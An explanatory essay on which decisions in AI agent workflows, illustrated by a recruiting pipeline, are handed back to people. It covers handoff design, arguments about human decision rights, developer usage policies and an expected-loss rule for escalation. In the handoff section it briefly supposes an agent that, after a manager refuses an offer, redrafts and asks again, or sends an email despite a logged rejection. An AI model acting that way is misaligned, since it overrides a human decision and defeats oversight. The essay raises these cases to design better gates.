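# Which decisions an AI workflow should hand back to a person: hiring choices, access grants and external commitments

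## What a material judgment is and how a workflow hands one back

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as email, databases and web forms. Organisations use agents in workflows, which are sequences of steps that agents and people share and that end in a business result such as a paid invoice or a filled vacancy. Most steps are routine, but a few are decisions with lasting effects, and the workflow's designer must decide which of these the agent should hand back. An agent hands a decision back when it stops before the decision takes effect and passes it to a named person who has the authority and information to make it.

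### The recruiting workflow

Suppose a company advertises a post and receives 400 applications. An agent extracts facts such as qualifications and years of experience from each one, then scores the candidates against the job criteria and ranks them. It books interviews with those near the top. Later it drafts an offer to the preferred candidate, opens accounts for the new employee and orders a background check from an outside vendor. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a data protection think tank, employers already use systems that summarise candidates, hold conversational interviews and can run multi-step workflows with limited human intervention.

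The recruiting workflow involves three kinds of material decision. The first is the hiring choice, which selects some candidates and rejects the rest. If the agent books interviews with the top twelve candidates in its ranking, the other 388 have probably lost the job at that moment, even though no step is labelled "rejection". The new accounts are access grants, which give a person, program or agent a permission it did not have before. An account with payroll rights, for example, lets a newcomer read or change colleagues' records. The offer and the vendor order are external commitments, statements or acts that bind the organisation to an outsider. The company must honour them once the candidate accepts and the vendor starts work.

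### What makes a judgment material

A material judgment is a decision that lastingly changes someone's opportunities, someone's powers or an organisation's obligations, and that requires weighing reasons as well as applying a fixed rule. The phrase is a description rather than a settled term of art, and the nearest legal terms are worded differently. *Algorithmic Bosses* (2026), a set of conference slides from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, lists two. A "significant decision" results in someone being given or denied work opportunities or pay, which covers hiring, promotion and dismissal. A "consequential decision" concerns, among other things, whether a person can access, is eligible for or is selected for something in a domain that the law covers. US federal policy also has a "high-impact" category, which depends partly on whether a decision has a "legal, material,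 binding, or significant effect".

Lawyers have used the word "material" for much longer, mostly about facts. FindLaw's *Material*, an entry from a Merriam-Webster law dictionary, defines it as "being of real importance or consequence" and, more narrowly, as whatever a reasonable person would consider in making a decision. Courts ask whether a statement could have influenced a decision. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 911 Materiality* quotes the most common version of this test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kungys v. United States* (1988), under which a misrepresentation is material if it had "a natural tendency to influence" the official decision, or could have influenced it. In that case, the government wanted to revoke a man's citizenship because he had misstated the date and place of his birth. The Court saw no showing that the date and place were themselves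 relevant to his qualifications for citizenship. A statement can therefore be false, even deliberately, without being material.

The threshold for materiality depends on the setting. For investors, a fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would think it important. This test comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) and appears under *materiality* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. The threshold is far higher in mergers. The law firm Weil explains in *Defining "Material"* that, under Delaware precedent, an event has a "material adverse effect" on a target company only if it substantially threatens the company's overall earning potential over a significant period.

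"Material" describes the decision and its effects when applied to a judgment, but these tests for false statements and investor disclosures apply it to the facts used to make a decision. In the recruiting workflow, an agent that misreads the expiry date on a nurse's licence has made no material judgment, since it was only extracting a fact. The error is still material in the courts' sense because it could change who gets an interview. Handing the final choice to a manager does not correct the error unless the manager can see the licence.

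Moving an interview from Tuesday to Thursday is a clerical step, not a material judgment, because it does not change the candidate's chances and someone can move it back. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* uses meeting scheduling to illustrate four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the second, the system drafts an invitation for approval. At the third, it schedules the meeting under delegated permissions and notifies the user. At the highest, it monitors people's availability, reschedules within set constraints and passes exceptions to a person. Even that seems acceptable for most interviews. But rescheduling is no longer clerical if it affects the outcome, as when the only free slot falls after the panel has made its choice and moving the interview would end the candidacy.

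The other half of the definition, about weighing reasons, excludes some decisions with large effects. For example, a hospital that requires a current licence will turn away a surgeon without one, and nobody weighs anything. According to IAPP's summary, the UK data regulator also sees no "decision" where there is no "consideration", as with binary eligibility criteria. Such cases lack what *Designing Decision Rights for AI* calls ambiguity, which is how far the data leaves the answer open. That 2026 briefing from MIT CISR, a business research centre, drew on interviews with executives at nine companies.

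Job criteria are rarely as clear as a licence, though. "Three years of relevant experience" looks like a rule, but someone has to decide what is relevant. This may be one reason to define material judgments more broadly, as Kupor (2026) does in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. Kupor, the director of the US government's personnel agency, presumes that even screening résumés against minimum qualifications is high-impact, and leaves agencies to document why a particular use is not. Kupor also wants officials to validate an AI-drafted scoring scheme against the actual duties of the post before using it, since the scheme governs how they evaluate every applicant. In the recruiting workflow, then, whoever sets the weights has made a material judgment about all 400 candidates before the agent opens the first application.

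### Four functions in one workflow

Asking whether a company has automated hiring is too coarse, because it can automate some parts of the work and leave others to people. An older scale by Sheridan and Verplank ranked automation on ten levels, from manual control to full automation. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) instead divided the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each can be automated to a different degree, so a designer can use the model to decide which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. In hiring, for example, a manager who used to read applications might now read rankings.

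The recruiting workflow divides as follows.

| Step | Function | Material judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Receive 400 applications and extract facts | Gathering information | None |
| Score and rank candidates | Analysing information | None, unless a cut-off turns the ranking into a choice |
| Select candidates and reject the rest | Choosing | Hiring |
| Book or move interviews | Carrying out | Normally none |
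| Draft and send the offer | Choosing the terms, then carrying out | Commitment |
| Open accounts | Choosing the permissions, then carrying out | Access |
| Order the background check | Choosing the vendor and scope, then carrying out | Commitment |

The last three rows each contain two functions, though everyday wording makes them sound like one. For example, "open the accounts" includes choosing whether the new employee can only read the customer database or also edit it, and then typing in the details. The workflow should hand the choice back to a person, after which the agent can do the typing.

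Kupor divides the work similarly just before a final job offer. An AI system may check the case file for missing documents and inconsistencies, while an authorised official resolves what it flags and decides whether the offer can proceed. Delay matters here as well as refusal, because both affect a person's access to the job. An agent that sets a file aside as "incomplete" without telling anyone can therefore make a material judgment even if it never selects a candidate.

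Ranking is the hardest step to classify as analysis or decision. A ranked list is analysis as long as a person reads it, looks into the candidates and might pick the fifteenth name. If the workflow automatically invites the top twelve, the list becomes the decision, even if the software scores candidates in the same way.

### How a handoff works

Companies often write approval steps into each application separately. In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) propose a shared software component that handles human involvement for many agents. Their design must specify when to involve a person, whom to involve, what kind of response is needed and which channel to use for the request.

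A handoff begins with a trigger, the condition that stops the agent. The trigger can be a type of action, such as sending any message that states a salary, or a state of the task, such as low confidence in a match. In its documentation, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends sorting actions in advance into those the agent takes alone, those it reports and those that need approval. People disagree about which actions belong in which group, but every scheme needs some test that software can apply when the agent is about to act.

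The agent then pauses, sends a structured request, and either checks at intervals for an answer or waits for the component to deliver one. The letter remains a draft in the meantime, and the pause is useful only if the draft cannot be sent another way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from an effective gate, which connects the reviewer's answer to the point where the system permits or blocks the action. If the agent can still send the email after the manager's "no" is logged, the company has only an advisory review.

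The request needs a named decider. Cheng and Cheng have the system look up the right role at the time of the request, so that a financial approval goes to a manager in the relevant reporting line and a compliance question goes to the designated officer. For the offer, this might be the hiring manager who holds the budget. The decider can be different from the person responsible for the agent. For example, a head of recruitment could own the agent while an engineering manager decides on this offer. One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that MIT CISR studied, deploys no agent without a business owner accountable for its outcomes, and the Canadian guide calls for a named accountable role with a delegate during absences. When the engineering manager is on leave, the request has to reach someone with equal authority to avoid delaying the candidate.

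Whether a handoff is real depends largely on what the decider sees. For Cheng and Cheng, this includes the state of the task, the proposed action, the agent's confidence and the applicable constraints. For the offer, a workable request would contain the draft letter, the salary band, the interview notes, the application and the other finalists. A screen with only a name and an approval button gives the manager authority without information, so it doesn't fully hand the decision back.

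The person can answer with more than yes or no. Cheng and Cheng allow approval, rejection and deferral. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways to interrupt an agent besides allowing or denying an action: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. In recruiting, the manager might modify the salary, defer the offer until a reference arrives or escalate it to a director because it exceeds the band. For the accounts, an administrator could narrow full access to read-only or roll back the grant by closing an account. Rolling back does little for a letter that the candidate has already read.

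Once the person answers, the agent resumes and should do only what that person approved. If the manager raises the salary, the offer letter must show the new figure. The workflow should also specify what happens after a refusal, perhaps a return to the shortlist, because an agent instructed only to get an offer out may redraft it and ask again. The candidate may also have withdrawn during the wait, which would make last week's approval out of date.

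The last part is the record. In Cheng and Cheng's design, the response states whether a person or an automated process made the decision, which matters because the component can answer some requests without involving anyone. The Canadian guide requires actions, approvals and key inputs to be logged in a system the agent cannot alter. Tallam wants a structured, tamper-evident record of every decision, complete enough for an auditor to reconstruct what happened. If a rejected candidate complains six months later, the company can use such a record to establish who decided and what that person saw.

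### Approval, choice and review

People can enter a workflow in three quite different ways, and "human in the loop" often covers all of them.

When a workflow requires approval before an action, the agent proposes one action and a person allows or refuses it. For example, the agent might use an approval prompt to ask whether to send a specific offer to a candidate. The agent has already framed the question, and the person may not see the runner-up.

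A person does more of the work when choosing among options. The agent lays out five finalists with the evidence for each, and the manager picks one for her own reasons. Cheng and Cheng, following earlier work by Natarajan and colleagues, call this kind of decision support "AI-in-the-loop", because the person remains the main decision-maker and the AI assists. They say the risk here is that the person misreads the output or relies on it too heavily, whereas the risk in an AI-driven system is that the AI itself acts wrongly.

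Under review afterwards, the agent acts and a person later inspects all or a sample of the results. This is supervision, not a handoff, because no decision comes back to a person before it takes effect. How much the review can correct depends on the step. A security team that finds excessive permissions can remove them, but it cannot undo what someone has already done with them. A candidate whom the agent wrongly rejected gains little from a later review if someone else has the job, though the next round of applicants may benefit.

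People disagree about which of these forms the recruiting workflow needs, and at which points. Some think that certain decisions belong to a person however accurate the system is, and choosing whom to hire is a leading candidate. Others think it depends on the stakes, how easily someone can reverse the decision and how uncertain the agent is, so an agent might settle one access grant alone and ask a person about the next. Still others think that people should review an agent's results and set the limits within which it may act, instead of approving each decision.

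## The view that some decisions belong to a person however accurate the system is

People can hold this view without claiming that a manager picks better candidates than an agent does, just as they can defend jury trials without claiming that juries err less often than judges. Four largely independent arguments support the view, so one can fail without undermining the others. They apply much better to hiring than to accounts or contracts.

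### Someone has to answer for the decision

The best-known version of the first argument is a slide that supposedly comes from a 1979 IBM training course. It states that a computer "can never be held accountable" and must therefore "never make a management decision". In *A computer can never be held accountable*, the software developer Simon Willison collected what people know about the slide's origin. Someone found the page among their father's work documents, and a flood later destroyed it. The image seems to have first appeared online in February 2017. Jonty Wareing asked IBM's archivists for the original and they could not find it, but branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The slide may well be genuine, but it is poor evidence of IBM's policy.

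The argument's first premise is that someone must be able to answer for any decision that lastingly affects a person, which means explaining it, taking the blame if it was wrong and putting it right. The second is that a machine cannot do this. An agent can produce an explanation, but it has no job or reputation to lose. The conclusion is that a person has to make the decision. For example, a rejected applicant may suspect that she was ranked lower because she spent two years caring for a parent. If a manager rejected her, she can complain about the manager, and a tribunal can question them. If only an agent considered her application, there is nobody to question about why she in particular was rejected.

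Holding the company responsible for its tools might not be enough, even though the applicant can sue it whoever or whatever rejected her. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains why. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, but neither can predict, even in principle, how a machine that learns will behave, so Matthias thought that neither could fairly bear the responsibility. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* puts his point in terms of degree, saying that the less people can directly control or intervene in a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

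Matthias probably overstates the legal gap, at least for office work. The law often makes employers liable for harm they did not foresee, and a company that deploys an unpredictable agent can be held responsible for that choice. The moral gap is harder to dismiss, because the company might pay compensation even though nobody in it decided to reject this applicant. Still, the argument shows only that some person must be responsible, not that a person must decide each case. The responsible person could be an executive who answers for the whole system, like the business owners at One New Zealand.

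### Reasons from someone who could have decided otherwise

The second argument is that if an organisation denies an applicant an important opportunity, it owes her its reasons. A reason here means something the decider weighed and could have weighed differently. A score involves no such weighing, and an explanation that software generates afterwards might not match the process that produced the score. So the reasons have to come from a person who could have decided differently.

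A rejected applicant might be told that she scored 61 and the cut-off was 64, or that the manager doubted she had led a team of this size because her references mention only projects. If she did lead such a team, she can respond to the second answer by saying so, and the manager might reconsider. A related difficulty, according to *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022), is that the "intent" and "reasoning" behind a rule derived from data are often opaque, so it is unclear what it would mean for such a rule to take due care over someone.

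Most hiring today doesn't meet this standard. Managers write "not quite the right fit", or invent a respectable reason for a decision they made on instinct, and many employers give rejected applicants no reasons at all. Defenders can reply that the managers are at fault and could do better. But an agent could also read the applicant's answer and change its ranking, and in that sense it could have decided otherwise. Defenders then have to say that the applicant deserves consideration from another human being, however good the explanation is. Many people share that intuition, but it is hard to see what evidence would persuade someone who doesn't.

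### The applicant who does not fit the categories

Binns (2022) makes the third argument most clearly, in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*. The argument rests on individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. A system that learns from data generalises from previous cases, so Binns concludes that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice.

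An applicant for a logistics post might have spent six years running supplies for a volunteer field hospital. Almost nobody in the company's past data has done anything similar, so the system finds no familiar job title and ranks her 210th of 400. The company could add a category for humanitarian work, which would help the next applicant like her, but a later applicant will be unusual in some other way. Even a system that judges 98% of the 400 applicants correctly misjudges eight of them, and those eight can't tell from its average accuracy that they were exceptions.

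Managers generalise too, often from fewer cases and with cruder stereotypes. The defender's claim therefore has to rest on a manager's ability to notice that an application is odd and put the usual pattern aside. The contrast with screening software was sharper when the software read only fixed fields. A language model can read the whole application, including the paragraph about the field hospital, and may identify that paragraph as important. The two sides would dispute whether the model is then judging the applicant on her merits or generalising from a much larger stock of cases.

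*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* proposes a less demanding test. Whether a rule respects a person's claim to be an exception depends on how individualised the rule is, how uncertain it is and how much harm it could do. An agent could perhaps pass this test by considering more detail about each applicant and sending doubtful applications to a manager. Someone who accepts that no longer reserves all hiring choices for people.

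### Choices that express what the organisation values

Suppose a company has two finalists for a job. One would do the job well from the first day, while the other needs a year of training but might eventually run the department. A model can estimate how long each is likely to stay, but it cannot learn from the data how much weight the company should give to next year compared with the next decade. If it is trained on past promotions, it will reproduce the preferences of past managers.

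The fourth argument generalises from such cases. Some choices partly settle what an organisation values, and data can't determine what it should value. People with the standing to speak for the organisation must therefore make those choices. Solove and Matsumi (2024) defend a similar position about decisions concerning people, which they think involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and might never be. They also argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on what is easy to quantify, and that this changes the nature of the decision. In hiring, "will she be a good colleague?" can become "will she stay for two years?" because the company has records of who stayed. The losing finalist has a legitimate grievance if she was rejected because of a priority that nobody at the company chose.

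However, a person could choose the priority in advance. A director might decide that long-term potential counts for 40% of the score, and the agent could apply that weight to every candidate. The best defence of the view is that people often discover what they value only when they face two real candidates, so weights set in advance will leave something out. That seems right when hiring a head of department. It is less convincing for twenty similar warehouse jobs, where the company might reasonably prefer to judge everyone by the same published criteria.

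### Access grants and commitments

Answerability is the reason that applies most widely outside hiring. If a new employee misuses payroll rights, the company needs to know who thought she should have them, and if an agent orders 400 background checks instead of one, someone has to explain the bill. But the responsible person could be whoever wrote the access policy or set the spending limit, for the reason already given.

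The duty to give reasons applies only weakly to access grants. An employee who is refused access to the customer database can usually ask her manager for help, and she has lost much less than a rejected job applicant. When access is granted, the people with most at stake may be the colleagues whose records she can now read, and nobody normally consults them. In the case of external commitments, a vendor that receives an order wants the company to honour it and has little interest in whether a person weighed the alternatives. Vendors that lost the business have a claim to reasons mainly where the buyer is a public body.

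The argument from individual justice fits access grants worst. Security teams often give permissions by role so that nobody gets special treatment, and judging each employee on her merits could make the system less fair and less safe. The argument applies better to some commitments, such as a refund for a bereaved customer whose situation the refund rules weren't written for. The argument from values also covers some commitments, such as whether to buy from a cheap supplier with a poor labour record, but it hardly applies to a standard order for a background check. Someone who wants a person to approve every access grant and every order therefore needs other arguments, mostly about security and legal exposure.

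### Developers' own rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restrict automated employment decisions in the terms their customers accept. Anthropic's rule is the most detailed. According to the law firm Marks & Clerk, in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), the company announced its current policy on 8 October 2026, effective 12 November. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, "a qualified person must meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before anyone uses it to implement a decision, and must have the authority to change it. The employment category includes "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates", so it covers the ranking of all 400 applicants as well as the final choice. The employer must also tell applicants that AI was involved. The current policy considerably extends the human-review requirement, which Anthropic described in August 2025 as applying only to consumer-facing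 outputs. That earlier scope may have left out an employer's internal ranking tool.

Anthropic's customers need no review when the model carries out a decision that a person has already made, or applies a fixed rule without exercising judgment about the individual. Anthropic also waives review for a few wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim. Hiring is not among them, perhaps because advancing one candidate usually means rejecting another. The requirement does not apply at all to business operations that neither advise nor decide about a specific individual, which would include most vendor orders.

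OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and employment is one of the areas. A copy saved in November 2025 says "high-stakes decisions" instead. The new text covers decisions, transactions, submissions and "other steps" that materially affect a person's interests. The change matters for agents because, under the earlier wording, an employer could have argued that inviting the top twelve candidates was only a scheduling step, not a decision.

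Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024, is looser. It bars automated decisions with "a material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision" in high-risk domains, including employment. Supervision could mean checking a sample of rejections afterwards, so a person might never consider a particular applicant's case. An older version of the policy, in a copy from September 2024, listed automated decisions in these domains as prohibited and did not mention supervision. Google presented the rewording as a simplification and told users in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it introduced no new policies.

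All three companies single out employment as a category, and none exempts a system for being more accurate than a recruiter, so their rules partly match this view. But all three let the AI recommend whom to reject as long as a person is involved. The companies also have a commercial reason to want a responsible person at the customer's organization. Anthropic, for example, specifies that the qualified person remains responsible for the accuracy of what the customer decides. The rules are good evidence of what developers currently permit, but much weaker evidence that any of the four arguments is sound.

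In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and co-authors argue for limiting what developers build as well as what customers do, because the risks to people increase as users cede more control to a system. This is a reason to keep people involved, but it weakens as the risk falls, whereas the four arguments are supposed to hold however accurate the system becomes. The paper is also aimed at full autonomy. An agent that could only rank and reject applicants would be far from fully autonomous, yet it would make a decision that, under the four arguments, belongs to a person.

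### A well-calibrated decision instead of a human one

The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued against this view in 2020. He considered several possible grounds for a right to a human decision, including accuracy across the population, people's interest in participating and hearing reasons, and the worry that automated decisions are not individual enough. He concluded that none of them supports a general right. *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, summarises his position as accepting that machines make mistakes but seeking "better machines rather than their substitution with humans". Engineers can correct a flawed system for everyone at once, and a right to a human decision might prevent that improvement. In his view, people can instead claim a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

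An essay in the magazine Psyche gives the example of an automated system that grades students, where most appeals come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low grades. If human reviewers give way to these parents, the grades will become less accurate overall. The essay therefore recommends reviewing how the tool performs across all its decisions, and whether it can improve, as well as looking at individual complaints. Appeals could make hiring decisions less accurate in the same way if it were mostly confident, well-connected applicants who demanded to speak to a manager.

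In statistics, a system is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, about 70% of the candidates it gives a 70% chance of doing well should do well. Calibration is useful but weak. If 40 of the 400 applicants would do the job well, a system that gave every applicant a 10% chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Huq also wants his right to address due process, privacy and discrimination. But in hiring, even statistical calibration is hard to check. The company learns how its recruits perform but never learns how the rejected applicants, who have the most reason to complain, would have performed, so it cannot easily check their scores.

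Defenders have a more basic reply, which is that calibration does not address their objection. An applicant who wanted reasons, or wanted someone to answer for the decision, gets neither from learning that the tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Huq considered some of these interests and found them insufficient for a general right. That leaves room for a narrower claim about a few decisions, and he conceded that algorithms might not match people at everything. He was writing about government, which probably makes the defender's case harder in private hiring, because a state generally owes its citizens more explanation than a firm owes its applicants. Still, a firm can have good reasons to leave hiring to its managers even if no applicant has a right to a human decision.

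Defenders of this view should accept that it can lead to more wrong decisions. If the agent would wrongly reject ten good applicants and the manager twenty, reserving the choice for the manager means that ten more good applicants are rejected, and they might not agree that having a human decide was worth it. Whether managers do choose worse is an empirical question, but anyone who reserves hiring for people "however accurate the system is" has to defend the policy in cases where managers are less accurate.

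### The decider who only takes the blame

Huq's objection is about accuracy, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, raises a problem for answerability itself. Elish studied high-profile accidents involving automated systems, and the media coverage that followed, and found that responsibility can fall on a person who had limited control over what the system did. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

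A recruiting workflow can easily make someone accountable for decisions she had little control over. For example, an agent might send a recruiter 388 proposed rejections on a Friday afternoon, with a score beside each name and a single button to approve them all, and she approves them. A year later, a rejected applicant shows that the ranking penalised career breaks, and the log names the recruiter as the decider. The recruiter did not choose the criteria, did not have time to read the applications and might have been questioned if she had delayed the process. The company has met the requirement for an accountable human, but nobody can tell the applicant why she was rejected.

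Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Solove and Matsumi, who want people to keep these decisions, agree that humans often review algorithmic output badly.

Defenders can accept all of this. Elish objects that people are blamed for outcomes they had little control over, and the argument from answerability also depends on blame and control belonging together. The person who answers for a decision must therefore have real control over it, a condition that data protection law is also meant to capture. In practice, the manager would read applications before seeing any scores, see the candidates whom the agent ranked low and have time to disagree, so that she chooses among candidates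 instead of approving a list.

At five minutes each, 400 applications take about 33 hours to read, most of a working week for one post. A company could let software make the first cut and reserve only the choice among finalists for a person, but then no person would consider the field-hospital applicant at number 210, whom the argument from individual justice was meant to protect. If the company will not spend the 33 hours, it would be more honest to tell applicants that the first cut is automatic and to hold the executive who approved the criteria responsible for it. Putting a recruiter's name on 388 rejections she never considered exposes her to blame without helping the applicants.

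## The view that stakes, reversibility and uncertainty should decide

On another view, an agent should ask a person when the benefits of asking outweigh the drawbacks and act alone otherwise, whether the decision concerns a job, an account or a meeting. People who hold this view might still hand back most hiring choices today, because mistakes in hiring are common, serious and hard to undo. But they would let an agent choose if it made few enough mistakes or the company could reverse them easily enough.

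Much of the view's appeal comes from how limited people's attention is. A manager who spends 33 hours reading applications cannot use those hours to check who has payroll rights. When a whole category of decisions is reserved for people, they have to review even the obvious cases. Supporters of this view would rather people focus on the cases where their attention prevents the most harm.

### The rule

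The decision to ask depends on five quantities:

- p is the chance that the agent's proposed action is wrong.
- q is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action.
- L is the loss that a wrong action causes.
- r is the share of that loss that someone can undo afterwards.
- c is the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × (1 − r) × L. If it asks, the company pays c whatever happens, and it still suffers the loss when the action is wrong and the reviewer misses it. The expected cost of asking is therefore c + p × (1 − q) × (1 − r) × L. Subtracting one from the other shows that asking is cheaper when

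p × q × (1 − r) × L > c

The left side is the loss that the question is expected to prevent. Because the four terms multiply, large stakes alone do not justify a question. Asking is pointless if the reviewer never notices mistakes, or if the company can undo the action completely and for free.

The rule leaves out the reviewer's own errors. A cautious administrator might refuse one correct request in twenty, and each refusal might cost $200 in lost work. If 98% of requests are correct, these refusals add about $10 to the average cost of asking the administrator. That $10 hardly matters for a dangerous permission, but it could easily outweigh the benefit of checking a routine one.

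### Where the rule comes from

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, Chow (1970) studied systems that sort patterns into classes, such as machines that read printed characters, and that can decline to classify doubtful cases. Engineers call this the reject option. Chow showed that the best policy is to decline whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

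*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same kind of threshold for language models. The agent makes a prediction, estimates its chance of being correct, and hands the case to a person if that estimate is below 1 − c/L. If an error is four times as bad as a question, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% confident. The paper treats the person's preference as the correct answer, so the reviewer is never wrong. It does not cover whether anyone can undo the error. Setting q to 1 and r to 0 in the longer rule gives the same result.

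If the reviewer is imperfect, the threshold falls to 1 − c/(q × (1 − r) × L). With the same costs and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, the agent should ask only when its confidence is below about 69%. This implies that a company should consult careless managers less, which can seem perverse, but it applies only to managers as they are. The company could still train them or give them better information, either of which would raise q.

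Horvitz (1999) applied similar reasoning to office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His example was LookOut, a program that read incoming email and helped the user schedule meetings in a calendar. It estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in between, and went ahead when it was high. Horvitz treated asking as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks, including interrupting someone who is busy.

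In a later line of research, "learning to defer", the system also takes into account what the person is good at. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trace it to papers by Madras and colleagues (2018) and by Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in which a classifier can route cases to a human expert. A manager might be good at judging engineers but bad at judging accountants. A system that had learned this from her past decisions could send her the uncertain engineering applications and send the accounting ones to someone else, even if its predictions were equally uncertain for both groups.

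The value of asking also depends on whether the other party takes over the task or only checks the work. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior AI agent can pass its task to a more reliable senior one, which takes it over. Ignoring the cost of the remaining steps, the junior agent should do this only if its confidence is below q − c/L, where q now means the senior agent's chance of being right. A junior agent that is 95% confident should therefore never pass the task to a senior agent that is right 90% of the time, however high the stakes. A reviewer who only checks for mistakes could still be useful, because she leaves most of the correct answers alone. So a company might reasonably want a manager to check an agent's work even if she would do that work less well herself.

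### The value of waiting

Under the rule, the AI asks a person so that they can catch an error. Asking also delays the action, and delay can be valuable in itself. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when people might later learn more about what it is worth undeveloped. Developing the land now gives up the chance to use that information, whereas preserving it leaves both options open. They concluded that this lost option counts against an irreversible choice, even for a risk-neutral decision-maker.

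Sending an offer letter has the same structure. Suppose, with invented figures, that the last reference for a preferred candidate will arrive in two days and has a 90% chance of being good. Hiring her is worth $10,000 to the company if the reference is good and costs it $40,000 if the reference is bad. Sending the offer now is worth $5,000 on average, so an agent that only checked for a positive expected value would send it. Waiting costs $500 because she might lose interest, but it lets the company make the offer only if the reference is good, so waiting is worth $8,500 on average.

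The extra $3,500 comes from the reference, not from a manager noticing anything, and it would disappear if no new information were on its way or if the company could withdraw the offer freely. An agent might therefore do better to wait than to ask. But if the candidate has another offer that expires tonight, holding the letter back could be as final as sending it.

An agent can sometimes avoid the dilemma by making the action easier to undo. It could make a job offer conditional on a satisfactory reference, or open an account that expires after a day. Both raise r, so the agent has less need to ask a person. Reversibility depends partly on how the company designs the workflow, and engineers who make actions easier to undo can save managers a lot of interruptions.

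### Three decisions from the recruiting workflow

All the figures in the table are invented. They are based on assumed costs of 50 cents for half a minute of a manager's time and $15 for a careful look at an application or an access request.

| Decision | p | q | r | L | Loss prevented by asking | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email moving an interview | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.9 | $50 | $0.08 | $0.50 | Act |
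| Open an administrator account | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.25 | $200,000 | $2,400 | $15 | Ask |
| Reject an applicant, counting only the firm's loss | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | $50 | $8 | $15 | Act |
| Reject an applicant, counting her loss too | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | $2,050 | $328 | $15 | Ask |

The agent is equally likely to be wrong about the email and the administrator account, so its confidence cannot explain why it should ask a person only about the account. It should ask because a mistake with the account could cause a larger loss, and the company could recover less of it. Someone can send a second email to correct the first, but closing the account does not retrieve data that its user has already copied.

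Wrongly rejecting the applicant costs the firm little, because it has 399 others and will probably find someone nearly as good. If only the firm's losses count, the agent should reject her without asking, even though it has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If the calculation includes the $2,000 that she loses, asking is worth more than twenty times what it costs. The firm would need to count only about $44 of her loss, or just over 2%, to justify asking.

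Which decisions go back to a person under this rule depends on whose losses count, and the rule doesn't specify that. A company that ignores applicants' losses can follow it and still automate nearly every rejection. If the law lets applicants claim damages, part of their loss becomes the company's. Otherwise, someone has to make a value judgment about how much the losses of people the company will never employ should count before the agent can apply the rule.

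Adding the applicant's whole loss may also overstate the net loss from a mistaken rejection. If the company has one post to fill, correcting the mistake may take the job away from someone else, who would then lose something similar. If everyone counted equally, her $2,000 might mostly cancel out. Most people would still think she has a better claim than a rival who benefited from a mistake, but that is a judgment about fairness, which the rule doesn't include.

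People who think that hiring belongs to humans would object to weighing costs at all. If an applicant is owed consideration by another person, depriving her of it cannot be weighed against $15 of a manager's time. Supporters of the rule could add this wrong to L, but nobody knows what dollar value to give it, and a high enough value would justify asking a person about any decision. They would do better to admit that the rule covers only the consequences of a decision, and that someone who thinks more is at stake will need another argument.

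### A simpler rule for software

Engineers rarely calculate expected losses for each action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), a handbook for building agents, gives a rule with three separate tests. The agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds the amount it may spend alone.

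The two rules can lead to different decisions. Roitman lists sending emails, deleting files and making purchases among the irreversible actions that need explicit confirmation. An agent following the handbook would ask about the rescheduled interview, even though the question costs six times what it saves. The same agent might open the administrator account without asking. If it is 98% sure, it passes a 90% confidence threshold. An engineer might leave opening an account off the irreversible list because someone can close the account later. Opening the account also costs nothing, and the spending limit covers only what the agent pays, so the decision would not take into account the $200,000 of possible damage.

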